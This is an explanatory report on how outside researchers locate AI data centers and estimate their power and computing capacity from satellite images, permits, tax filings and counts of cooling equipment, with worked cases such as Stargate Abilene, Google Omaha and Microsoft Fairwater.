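# Mapping AI data centers from satellite imagery, permits and power filings

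## What an AI data center is and what it shows to outsiders

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses chips specialized for training and running artificial intelligence systems. Some belong to the company that uses the chips, and others belong to landlords who rent out space and power for other companies' servers, an arrangement called colocation. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Owners seldom say how large their data centers are or when they will start operating, but the buildings are visible, much of the cooling equipment is outdoors, and builders have to file documents with local authorities. Outside researchers use this evidence to estimate how much power and computing capacity a site has, date its construction and try to identify its users.

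Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs a public database of AI data centers. It counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart) and share a chip owner or an operator. One entry can therefore be a single hall or a whole campus, so a count of sites means little without power figures.

Different groups want these figures for different reasons. Researchers use them to estimate the industry's footprint. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled details of 403 very large ("hyperscale") American sites and estimated that these used at least 2.1% of the country's electricity. Grid planners have to deal with much higher shares in some places. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports that hyperscale sites take 10% or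 more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Cloud companies, equipment suppliers and investors pay for SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial forecast of who is adding capacity and where. Residents want to know how data centers affect their electricity bills and air quality. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds the effect on local electricity prices still unclear, but cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide in Memphis after xAI (now SpaceXAI) installed gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site. Governments want to plan energy supply and monitor foreign competitors.

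### The path of electricity

Power reaches a site from the grid, from a plant on the premises, or from both. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the route from the grid to the servers. A large campus usually sits near a transmission line that runs at more than 100,000 volts. High voltage saves energy because the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current, and at ten times the voltage the same power needs a tenth of the current. High voltage is also dangerous close to buildings, so the campus needs a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the supply to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. Cabinets of breakers and meters then distribute the power to smaller transformers beside the data halls, which hold the servers. These transformers lower the voltage to 415 volts.

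Each of the smaller transformers has a backup generator next to it, usually diesel. If the grid fails, a switch moves the load to the generators, which take about a minute to start, and batteries power the servers in the meantime. Power flows from the batteries to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A separate branch feeds the cooling equipment.

The layout repeats in blocks, which makes it easier to count from overhead images. At one Microsoft site, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each building has about 48 megawatts (MW) of computing load, split across five halls of 9.6 MW each. The image shows four generators per hall. If each generator supplies 3 MW, a common size there, a hall has 12 MW of backup power for 9.6 MW of computing. The extra 2.4 MW presumably covers cooling, losses and some margin.

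Many newer sites also generate their own electricity, called behind-the-meter power because it never passes through the utility's meter. Because grid connections have been slow to get, companies have mostly turned to natural gas turbines, as Ostrovsky explains. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, was to start on gas turbines and add grid power later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Even a site with its own plant will almost always get a substation eventually.

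### Why the power has to leave as heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server turns into heat. Current warms the circuits as it meets resistance, and chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. The signals that carry the results out of the building contain a negligible amount. A data center drawing 200 MW therefore gives off about 200 MW of heat. In *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a 2026 conference paper on reusing this heat, Umland, Goetzler and colleagues calculate that a site with 250 MW of computing load, running at full load all year, would give off as much heat as 200,000 average American homes need for space and water heating.

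A data center must remove heat as fast as its chips produce it, or the chips will overheat. Builders must therefore install enough cooling to match the electrical load, so someone who can count the cooling units and gauge their size can estimate that load.

AI sites make this easier than older data centers did, because they pack so much power into so little space. An ordinary server rack uses around 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over 2 meters tall that holds 72 AI chips, uses more than 100. Fans and air conditioning cannot cope at that density, as Epoch AI explains, so operators run a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, and the water carries it to equipment outside, usually of one of these types:

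- An air-cooled chiller is a rectangular unit with rows of fans. It works like a refrigerator, chilling the water and blowing the heat into the air.
- A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water, usually under a few large fans. The chiller that works with it often sits indoors, out of sight.
- A dry cooler is an array of fans and coils that evaporates no water. Some sources call similar arrays air-cooled condensers.

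Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies a modern AI data center by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The hall alone is weak evidence, since a warehouse can have the same large flat roof. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Generators look like plain containers in neat rows along the building and, unlike chillers, have no fans. A substation in the United States is an open grey lot with metal frames and boxes, but in China and the United Arab Emirates the same equipment may be inside a building.

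Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

### Units: IT power, facility power and H100-equivalents

IT power is the peak electrical power available to servers, storage and networking. Facility power is IT power plus what the site needs for cooling, conversion losses and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

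facility power = IT power × peak PUE

When two of the buildings at Stargate Abilene were operating, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 206 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that makes 288 MW of facility power. With a PUE of 1.2, it would have been 247 MW.

Companies usually publish a different PUE, the average over a year of operation. Google's averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The peak ratio should be somewhat higher, because cooling works hardest on the hottest days and the site must have enough capacity for them. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The 1.4 averages two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. The Uptime figure, at least, is an ordinary PUE rather than a peak one, so 1.4 is a sensible default,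 but a site's actual peak ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

At sites built around Nvidia's GB200 generation, about 41 of every 100 MW at the site boundary reach the AI chips, by Epoch AI's multipliers. The rest of the servers take about 22 MW, other IT equipment takes 9, and cooling, losses and lighting take the remainder. To estimate a site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other IT equipment, and by 1.4 for the facility, for a combined multiplier of 2.44.

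Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than megawatts, because newer chips do more computing per watt. A data center's H100e is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. This low-precision format is common in AI training, and one H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. The 206 MW at Abilene corresponded to 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 255,000 H100e. This is a theoretical maximum based on data sheets, and real workloads achieve less.

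A site with more power can have less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity, while Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100 equivalents.

Press reports often give power in megawatts or gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or total facility power. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of one gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more would come online in 2026. The forecast came from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which counted total facility power. By IT power, only two sites had passed a gigawatt at the end of November 2026. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power, or about 1,150 MW of facility power at a ratio of 1.4, so it passes a gigawatt only by facility power. Epoch AI has since switched its headline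 figure to IT power, so even numbers from the same database need checking before anyone compares them across years.

Capacity can also be confused with use. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) warned that hardware rarely runs at full load and that a site typically consumes less power than its capacity suggests. They also complained that the industry uses many key terms ambiguously for marketing.

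### The scale in late 2026

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. Average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, which would put their actual draw at roughly 12 to 16 GW. The sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The five largest by IT power are all in the United States:

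| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

These totals go out of date quickly. A slightly earlier version of the same page listed 96 sites and 15.1 GW, and half of the increase since then came from Colossus 2, which went from 946 to 1,246 MW. Growth in the number of sites is a poor guide to the pace of construction. The database had 13 entries when it opened in November 2025 and 86 by September 2026, but much of that rise came from researchers adding sites they had not yet covered. A better guide is the IT power of the largest site at any given time, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

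### Kinds of evidence

Some kinds of sources show what a company plans for a site, some show how far construction has progressed, and some show what is running now.

- Satellite and aerial images show progress, from cleared land to finished roofs, and once the cooling units are in place they allow a rough estimate of present capacity.
- Air permits show plans, namely how many generators and turbines a company intends to install and how large they are.
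- Building permits show plans too, such as the number of buildings and their exact address.
- Grid filings show how much power a company has asked for or expects to need, which is again a plan.
- Company statements can show plans, progress or present capacity, but the company chooses what to reveal and when.
- Local news shows that a plan exists and roughly where, sometimes before there is anything to photograph.

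Plans are the easiest of these to find and to overrate. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW each. Uptime expects half of them to be built and half of those to reach their projected capacity, and concludes that about a quarter of the planned power will be actively used. That estimate looks a little pessimistic, since a campus that falls short of its target still uses some power, but most of the announced power would not materialize even under a more generous estimate.

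Permits can also understate what is on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Company statements about progress also need to be checked against images. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from April 3 showed that workers had not yet finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation's report allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

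Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellite images cannot show chips through a roof, but defends their use for the more modest purposes of checking construction and broadly estimating capacity, alongside other records.

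## Finding a site: news, building permits, tax agreements and wide-area images

A search for a data center usually starts with text. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and its own earlier list of AI chip clusters. It learned of Goodnight, a campus in the Texas Panhandle, from the data company Aterio, and of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. A lead may name only a county or town, and the researcher then has to find the right buildings there.

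### Madison County and New Albany

Epoch AI's researchers had read that some of the Mississippi data centers were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. In a sharper aerial image, the buildings looked like an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana, which they took as confirmation.

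The comparison with Indiana contributed most to the identification. Cleared land and a large roof only show that someone is building something. Amazon repeats its designs, so one confirmed site helps to identify the next. Comparing designs wouldn't help much with a developer's first data center.

Google Earth images can be months or years old, so Epoch AI also looks for recent changes using Sentinel-2, a European satellite program whose images are blurrier but free and up to date.

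Baxtel, a data center directory, lists both of Amazon's sites in Madison County, the Madison County Mega Site outside Canton and the Costas Property in Ridgeland. Because Amazon wasn't hiding these sites, the case illustrates the search well but doesn't prove that the same steps would expose a secret site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* now dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and estimates that five working buildings have 284 MW of IT power.

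Researchers sometimes find data centers by accident. Epoch AI was searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for one part of Meta's Prometheus data center. Its notes, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describe Prometheus as a mix of weatherproof tents, colocation space and Meta's traditional buildings. In the same park, the researchers also found sites belonging to Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Land that suits one data center often suits others, so it is worth checking the area around a known site.

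The Federation of American Scientists doubts that researchers can find hyperscale sites in images without already knowing the sites' locations, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Epoch AI's finds don't contradict this, since in both places the researchers already knew which county or business park to search.

### Choosing the images

Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. A hall at Goodnight, with a floor area of about 45,000 square meters, fills roughly 450 pixels, enough to show that a building is going up. In an image with 30 cm pixels, the same hall fills about 500,000. The finer resolution matters most for equipment, because even the unusually large cooling-tower fans at Google's Omaha data center, which are 5.5 meters across, are smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel.

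| Images | Pixel size | Timing | Cost | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | About every five days | Free | Cleared land, new buildings |
| Google Earth | Varies | Whatever dates Google has | Free | Recognizing building designs |
| Commercial satellites | About 30 to 50 cm at the sharp end | From an archive, or ordered for a date | $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Generators, cooling units, fans |

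According to the Federation's guidelines, an analyst can identify halls, substations and generators in 50 cm images, but can make out the small fans on air-cooled chillers only in images finer than 30 cm. Even at $15 per square kilometer, such images of all of Madison County would cost more than $28,000, while a single image of a known site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. It therefore makes sense to search with free images and buy detailed ones only once the coordinates are known.

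Coarse images can also mislead. At Ajman, the Emirati site discussed above, a Sentinel-2 image from October 2024 showed a dark line inside the perimeter, which fitted the builder's announcement that it had broken ground. A sharper Google Earth image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road. The announcement was still accurate, but the first image was too coarse to identify the road.

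Buyers can choose an existing image from an archive or pay a satellite operator to take a new one, which the industry calls tasking. Archive images are easier to get, but buyers can use a new one to answer a specific question if the weather allows. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, commissioned an image of the Goodnight campus in February 2026 and describes it in *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*. The image showed two completed buildings and four under construction, but no sign of the gas turbines for which the developer had sought a permit a month earlier.

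### Tax agreements and building records

If the images aren't enough to locate a site, a local document often gives the location. For example, many builders want a tax break, and negotiating one with a county leaves records.

In a tax abatement agreement, a local government gives up some property tax in return for investment. Texas law requires a public notice of the agreement. A notice from Guadalupe County names the owner as Palomino Alpha, LLC, and describes a multi-building data center campus on 942 acres, costing at least $600 million. The agreements can also contain technical conditions, because Texas counties have few other ways to influence a project. RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* reports that commissioners in Floyd County want to protect groundwater by requiring air cooling in any agreement for a proposed Amazon campus.

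Crusoe, which also developed Stargate Abilene, submitted tax papers for the Goodnight site to Armstrong County in August 2024, according to Cleanview. Anyone who obtained them then would have learned of the site nine months before the first land clearing, which Epoch AI's *Goodnight* dates to May 2025, and 15 months before Google announced its Armstrong County project in November 2025.

They would also have had a fairly full plan. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* summarizes the early material, which described a $29 billion, 1,030 MW campus with up to 530 MW in four buildings and 500 MW in three more. The last page of the original agreement had blueprints and specifications, and the building designs matched those of Stargate. Crusoe later amended the filings to add gas turbines and batteries. New Project Media noticed that the new filings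 left out some details and suspected that the layout might change. Epoch AI, which also cites an amended agreement with updated blueprints, now expects six buildings instead of seven.

State construction filings are less useful as an early warning but very precise. Texas has builders register projects with its licensing department, which oversees rules on access for disabled people. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for "Llano Building 1" gives a street address in the town of Claude, a cost of $292 million, a floor area of 484,954 square feet and the owner's name, GN DC1 LLC. The page does not mention Goodnight, Crusoe or Google. The owner registered the building three months after land clearing began.

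The cost and floor area still link the building to Crusoe. Six months earlier, Crusoe had registered a building at Abilene under its own name, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation page for that building also lists a cost of $292 million, with a floor area of 484,960 square feet. The two buildings are on different campuses, but they almost certainly share a design, because their listed costs are the same and their floor areas differ by only six square feet. A researcher who knew about the Abilene registration could have linked the anonymous owner in Claude to Crusoe without seeing the tax papers.

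The department's page for the interior of Building 1 also lists four data halls and a completion date of September 12, 2026. Such dates are the applicant's forecasts. Epoch AI compared the April 2026 images with progress at Abilene and concluded that the builders would miss this date. According to Data Center Map, another directory, people at a community open house that September were told that Google would get the first buildings in early 2027.

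Zoning filings can show a project's size and location. County filings for Project Blue, a proposed campus near Tucson, Arizona, described up to 10 buildings with 2.2 million square feet of space on 290 acres and identified the parcel by the roads beside it, according to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*. Water records can help identify the cooling method, because evaporative cooling uses far more water than air cooling. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Tucson officials had declined to discuss Project Blue's water and energy use until July 2025, when they released a 47-page development agreement with the expected figures. Air permits for backup generators can also include blueprints and an address.

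### Code names, shell companies and secrecy agreements

Developers often keep the name of the company that will use the data center out of these records. They give the project a code name, buy land through a shell company (a newly formed company with no obvious parent), and ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states for NBC News. In a majority, local officials had signed such agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies. A Minnesota legislator told Route Fifty (2025) that a technology company's employee working on "Project Bigfoot" attended public meetings and wrote to officials as "Ken Confidential".

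Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Tucson's city manager called the agreements standard practice for protecting business information from competitors. But residents may learn of a project too late to influence it, and officials may have to vote without knowing who will use the site.

Project Blue is a well-documented case of reporters getting past a confidentiality agreement. Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, established that Pima County had promised in 2023 to keep AWS's role secret for five years or until the project was complete. The county also promised to give AWS 10 days' notice of any public records request so that the company could ask a court to block the release.

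On July 7, 2025, Arizona Luminaria asked the county for emails and memos containing "Project Blue", "Data Center" or terms related to energy use. The documents it received included a one-page project profile from 2023 containing the sentence "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services (AWS)". The county administrator said that staff should have blacked out the name. When the Arizona Daily Star asked for the same document, the county refused to release it.

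So the reporters needed some luck, though a broad request improved their chances. They later obtained the secrecy agreement, which also named AWS. In September the county adopted a rule requiring it to disclose a company's name before any public body votes on the company's project.

The name soon went out of date. Tucson's council had voted in August to drop the project, which therefore lost access to the city's reclaimed water, and the developer switched to air cooling. Three sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had left because air cooling did not suit its operations, and that the developer was negotiating with Meta. A county supervisor confirmed Amazon's exit to KGUN 9, a local television station. The 2023 memo is good evidence of who was behind the project at the time, but a map that still relied on it would now be wrong.

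Elsewhere, people have requested the secrecy agreements directly. Spotlight PA (2026) obtained at least eight that Pennsylvania officials had signed. In Louisiana, records requests showed that at least five state senators had signed agreements for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The developer has since named the project, a $3.6 billion campus, Delta Forge 1. In Bessemer, Alabama, the city released an agreement only after legal threats, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*.

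Public records can give clues to who is behind a shell company. Quartz (2026) describes two Delaware companies in Arkansas, Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, that were fronts for Google and had the same manager. One had applied for permits on Google's behalf, and a search for the manager's name would have connected it to the other. Haskell County in Texas made its 2026 tax agreement with "Haskell DC Owner, LLC", but Crusoe's name appears in the same document as part of the tax zone's name, "Haskell County Crusoe RZ 2026".

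A filing can reveal a site's location even when the project is labeled confidential. Zabalist's *Confidential Data Center*, an aggregator's copy of a Texas construction filing, lists a street address in Floyd County, a $300 million cost and a floor area. Amazon has proposed a campus in the same county, but that alone does not show that the building is Amazon's.

### Searching the records with AI

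Permits are scattered across the databases of many local governments, and some governments don't put them online. Epoch AI often uses AI tools to find the right database and look for documents about a site. This is one way it gets a precise address when searching the images has failed. Its researchers still do some searches by hand and open the documents to check exact figures.

People and software can both miss a site by searching for the wrong term. A search for "Goodnight" in the Texas filings would miss Building 1, so Epoch AI points readers to "Llano" in the city of Claude. In Claremore, Oklahoma, even a search for "data center" would have failed. The Frontier found that in May 2025 the city council approved an equipment agreement with a developer's shell company and signed a utility agreement to power the site. The meeting's agenda did not indicate that the developer was planning a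 data center, and the plans only became public in December. Once a researcher has found a code name or shell company, it helps to repeat every search with that name.

AI tools also make it easy to compile a long list of projects without checking whether any of them is real. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, complain that AI-built trackers accept press releases at face value and then count the missing capacity as delayed. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset and so has a reason to be harsh. Their examples are persuasive all the same:

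- The developer of Data City announced 5,000 MW, including 300 MW in 2026. Its website had little beyond a contact button, and satellite images showed no physical progress.
- APR Energy planned the first phase of a 400 MW Texas campus for early 2026. When it announced this in June 2025, it was still looking for partners and customers.
- Cloudburst, also in Texas, is a real project with 1,200 MW planned in total, but the company promised only 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates had all 1,200 MW arriving that year.

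An image would have exposed the first error, and a careful reading of the companies' own statements would have caught the other two.

Signed contracts also need careful reading. The Haskell County agreement sets a 2031 completion goal for its first phase and a minimum investment of $1 billion, but another clause lets Crusoe's project company decide not to build any phase at all without breaching the contract. A person or a program could easily copy the goal and the investment figure into a table of future capacity and miss that clause.

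## Estimating power capacity from cooling and electrical equipment

A sharp image of a site shows the cooling units, generators and transformers around its buildings, and researchers can use these to estimate its power capacity. Cooling units are the best guide, because their capacity has to match the heat from the servers. Electrical equipment mostly sets limits on the estimate. Owners buy spares and build ahead for later phases, and an image doesn't show how much of the equipment is spare.

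### The cooling model

Epoch AI estimates power from cooling equipment in four steps:

1. Identify the type of unit: air-cooled chiller, cooling tower or dry cooler.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit, if the model for that type needs them.
4. Read the unit's capacity from a regression, a line fitted to the published specifications of hundreds of products.

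For air-cooled chillers, the number of fans is enough. The ones at Stargate Abilene have 24 each. A formula then converts cooling capacity into IT power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than IT equipment. Multiplying the resulting IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power. Epoch AI departs from its default ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 when it has evidence about a site. For example, air cooling tends to need a higher ratio than evaporative cooling.

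Counting fans helps estimate cooling capacity because chillers and dry coolers release heat into moving air. The heat removed equals the mass of air that passes through each second, times the air's specific heat, times the rise in its temperature. Fans of the same size and speed move the same amount of air, so twice as many fans can remove about twice as much heat. For example, in SPX Cooling Tech's *OlympusV adiabatic fluid cooler* (2026), the six-fan model has 20% more fans than the five-fan model and rejects 21% more heat when run dry.

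A cooling tower's capacity is harder to estimate from above. A fan draws air through a porous packing, called fill, while water trickles over it. Capacity depends on both the airflow and the volume of fill, but the fill is hidden, so researchers measure a visible dimension that grows with it. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023), a study of chillers and towers in the German city of Freiburg, used fan diameter. *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (Barth, Menberg and colleagues, 2025) used the tower's floor area.

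Barth and colleagues also tested their regressions against equipment of known capacity. For 36 chillers at a German research campus, the estimated total was 7.7% too high. For 596 cooling towers in Manhattan, it was 23% too high, and the average error for individual towers, weighted by size, was 48%. The model usually overestimated towers of more than 16 MW, so it may also overestimate those at AI data centers, where a single tower can be about that big.

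After Barth and colleagues corrected for these biases, their estimates still had an uncertainty of about 51% for a single building, but only about 2% for all of Manhattan, because errors in different buildings largely cancel out. A total for many data centers should also be more reliable than the estimate for any one of them, as long as the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

### Why cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power

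The cooling system has to remove the heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the servers, so its capacity must be higher than the IT power. Facility power is higher still, because it includes the electricity that runs the cooling system.

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb for non-IT electricity use: cooling typically takes 60 to 80%, electrical losses 15 to 30%, and lighting and everything else 5 to 20%. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would have 40 MW of overhead. Cooling would use 24 to 32 MW of that, and the remaining 8 to 16 MW would become extra heat indoors. The site would then need 108 to 116 MW of cooling, so the cooling overhead in the formula would be 1.08 to 1.16. The lower end is more likely at peak, when cooling takes a larger share of the overhead.

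### A worked example: Google's Omaha data center

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI uses it to illustrate the model, which gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. An air permit document seems to confirm this almost exactly. It gives a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm). By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gpm corresponds to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

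144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

But the permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, lists 14 towers with two cells each, and each cell circulates 5,160 gpm. One building has half of the total flow:

7 × 2 × 5,160 = 72,240 gpm

72,240 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 106 MW

Either the model's estimate is twice the permit value, or the 210.5 MW is for both buildings and Epoch AI's description mistakenly mentions only one. The second seems more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which fits 106 MW of cooling much better than 212 MW. In that case, anyone who took 210.5 MW as the capacity of a single building would overestimate it by a factor of two.

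Even 106 MW is a little high, because a building with 79 MW of IT power draws 95 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 and can't give off more heat than that. The choice of ton may explain the gap. A cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, while an ordinary ton of refrigeration is 12,000, because the tower also has to remove heat from the chiller's compressor. Barth and colleagues use about 3.51 kilowatts per ton for the same 3 gpm, because they want the cooling that reaches the building. By that conversion, the seven towers provide about 85 MW, which is between the building's IT power and its facility power. A spare tower would also explain the gap, since six towers could handle 91 MW.

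The permit limits water flow rather than heat, so it can't give an exact capacity. Three gallons per minute release 15,000 BTU per hour only if the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cools by 15°F, the same flow removes 50% more heat.

### Misreading the type: Microsoft's Fairwater

Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can cause a larger error in the power estimate than miscounting the fans. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, cools its main liquid loop with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. Fans that large are typical of cooling towers, and Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower model to them, which gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were dry coolers.

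Dividing 1.5 GW by 172 fans gives 8.7 MW per fan, which shows how the error arose. That figure would be reasonable for a cooling tower, since the slightly smaller fans at Omaha handle about 7.6 MW each. But a tower also evaporates water, which absorbs far more heat than the same flow of air can by warming up. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 2 MW per fan.

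Fairwater has been hard to estimate in other ways too. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected around a gigawatt for each building, but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. The current figure for the first building is about half that, even after adding 40% for cooling and losses.

Other evidence can help identify the type of cooling equipment. Clouds of vapor suggest cooling towers, while a company's description of a sealed loop suggests dry coolers. Microsoft says it filled Fairwater's loop once, during construction, and that the loop serves over 90% of the site's capacity. The rest uses outside air, with some water on very hot days. Each building is worth checking separately because equipment can differ within a campus. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* describes a Texas campus where one building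 has dry coolers and another has Google's usual evaporative towers.

### Fan speed, spare units, climate and idle equipment

According to Epoch AI, even with the right equipment type and an accurate count, true cooling capacity can be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on the fan speed the operator chooses, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. A faster fan moves more air, but its power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so an operator with plenty of space may prefer to install more fans and run them slowly. An image can't show how fast the fans run.

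Counting spare units makes the estimate too high. Operators install more chillers and cooling towers than they need so they can repair one without shutting down servers. If one tower in seven is a spare, a model that counts all seven overestimates the usable capacity by about 17%. The error is larger at a small building, where one spare is a bigger share of the total.

Empty space between units does not always mean that more will be installed. At another Google campus, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, the third building had four cooling towers in January 2026, three more under construction, and gaps that seemed to leave room for others. By July it had seven, like the first two buildings, but spaced farther apart, according to Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*. Counting every gap as a future tower would have overestimated the building's capacity.

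Climate affects how much heat each unit can remove. SPX rates its coolers for water that arrives at 46°C and air at 35°C, a difference of 11°C. If the air warmed to about 41°C and the water temperature stayed the same, the difference would halve and the unit would remove roughly half as much heat. Builders in hot places therefore need more units or warmer water to cool the same servers. A model that uses standard ratings will tend to overestimate IT power in hot places and underestimate it in cool ones. Humidity also affects cooling towers, because water evaporates more slowly in damp air.

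Finally, units may be installed but not running. In the January image of Council Bluffs, vapor was rising from five of the seven towers at each of the first two buildings. Epoch AI inferred that both buildings were running close to full capacity. That is plausible, since some towers may be spares and each tower can remove more heat in winter. But a tower can also run without a visible plume, so five is only the minimum number running at each building.

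Thermal cameras can give more direct evidence. SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a thermal drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) reports that some banks of the cooling array were distinctly warm while others were near air temperature. SynMax concluded that the array was running under partial or increasing load, two months after Microsoft declared the facility fully operational. Because the midday sun had warmed the roofs and concrete, SynMax relied on contrasts that sunlight would not produce, such as warm coils beside cooler fans.

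SynMax lists 114 MW of capacity for the same facility, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of 369 MW. SynMax's figure looks too low. It includes 72 MW for the hall beside the cooling array. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI supercomputers, reports that each rack there can draw 140 kW. At that rate, 72 MW would power about 510 racks, or 37,000 chips, but Microsoft has spoken of hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's estimate would be enough for around 190,000.

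The drone images also show that counting fans can miss capacity. The facility's other hall, which SynMax lists at 42 MW, has its cooling units along the sides and gave no strong thermal signal from above. A count of only the large array would miss this hall, much as fan counts would miss Amazon's standard buildings with no obvious fans.

### Transformers and power lines

Electrical equipment is easier to turn into a range than a single figure. Each kind tends to give either an upper or a lower limit on what the site can draw, with exceptions:

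| Equipment | Usual limit | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers | Upper | The site has its own power plant, or added fans raise the transformers' ratings |
| Transmission lines | Upper | The site has its own power plant, or the wires are heavier than assumed |
| Backup generators | Upper | The owner backs up only part of the site |
| Battery yard | Lower | The batteries also serve the grid |

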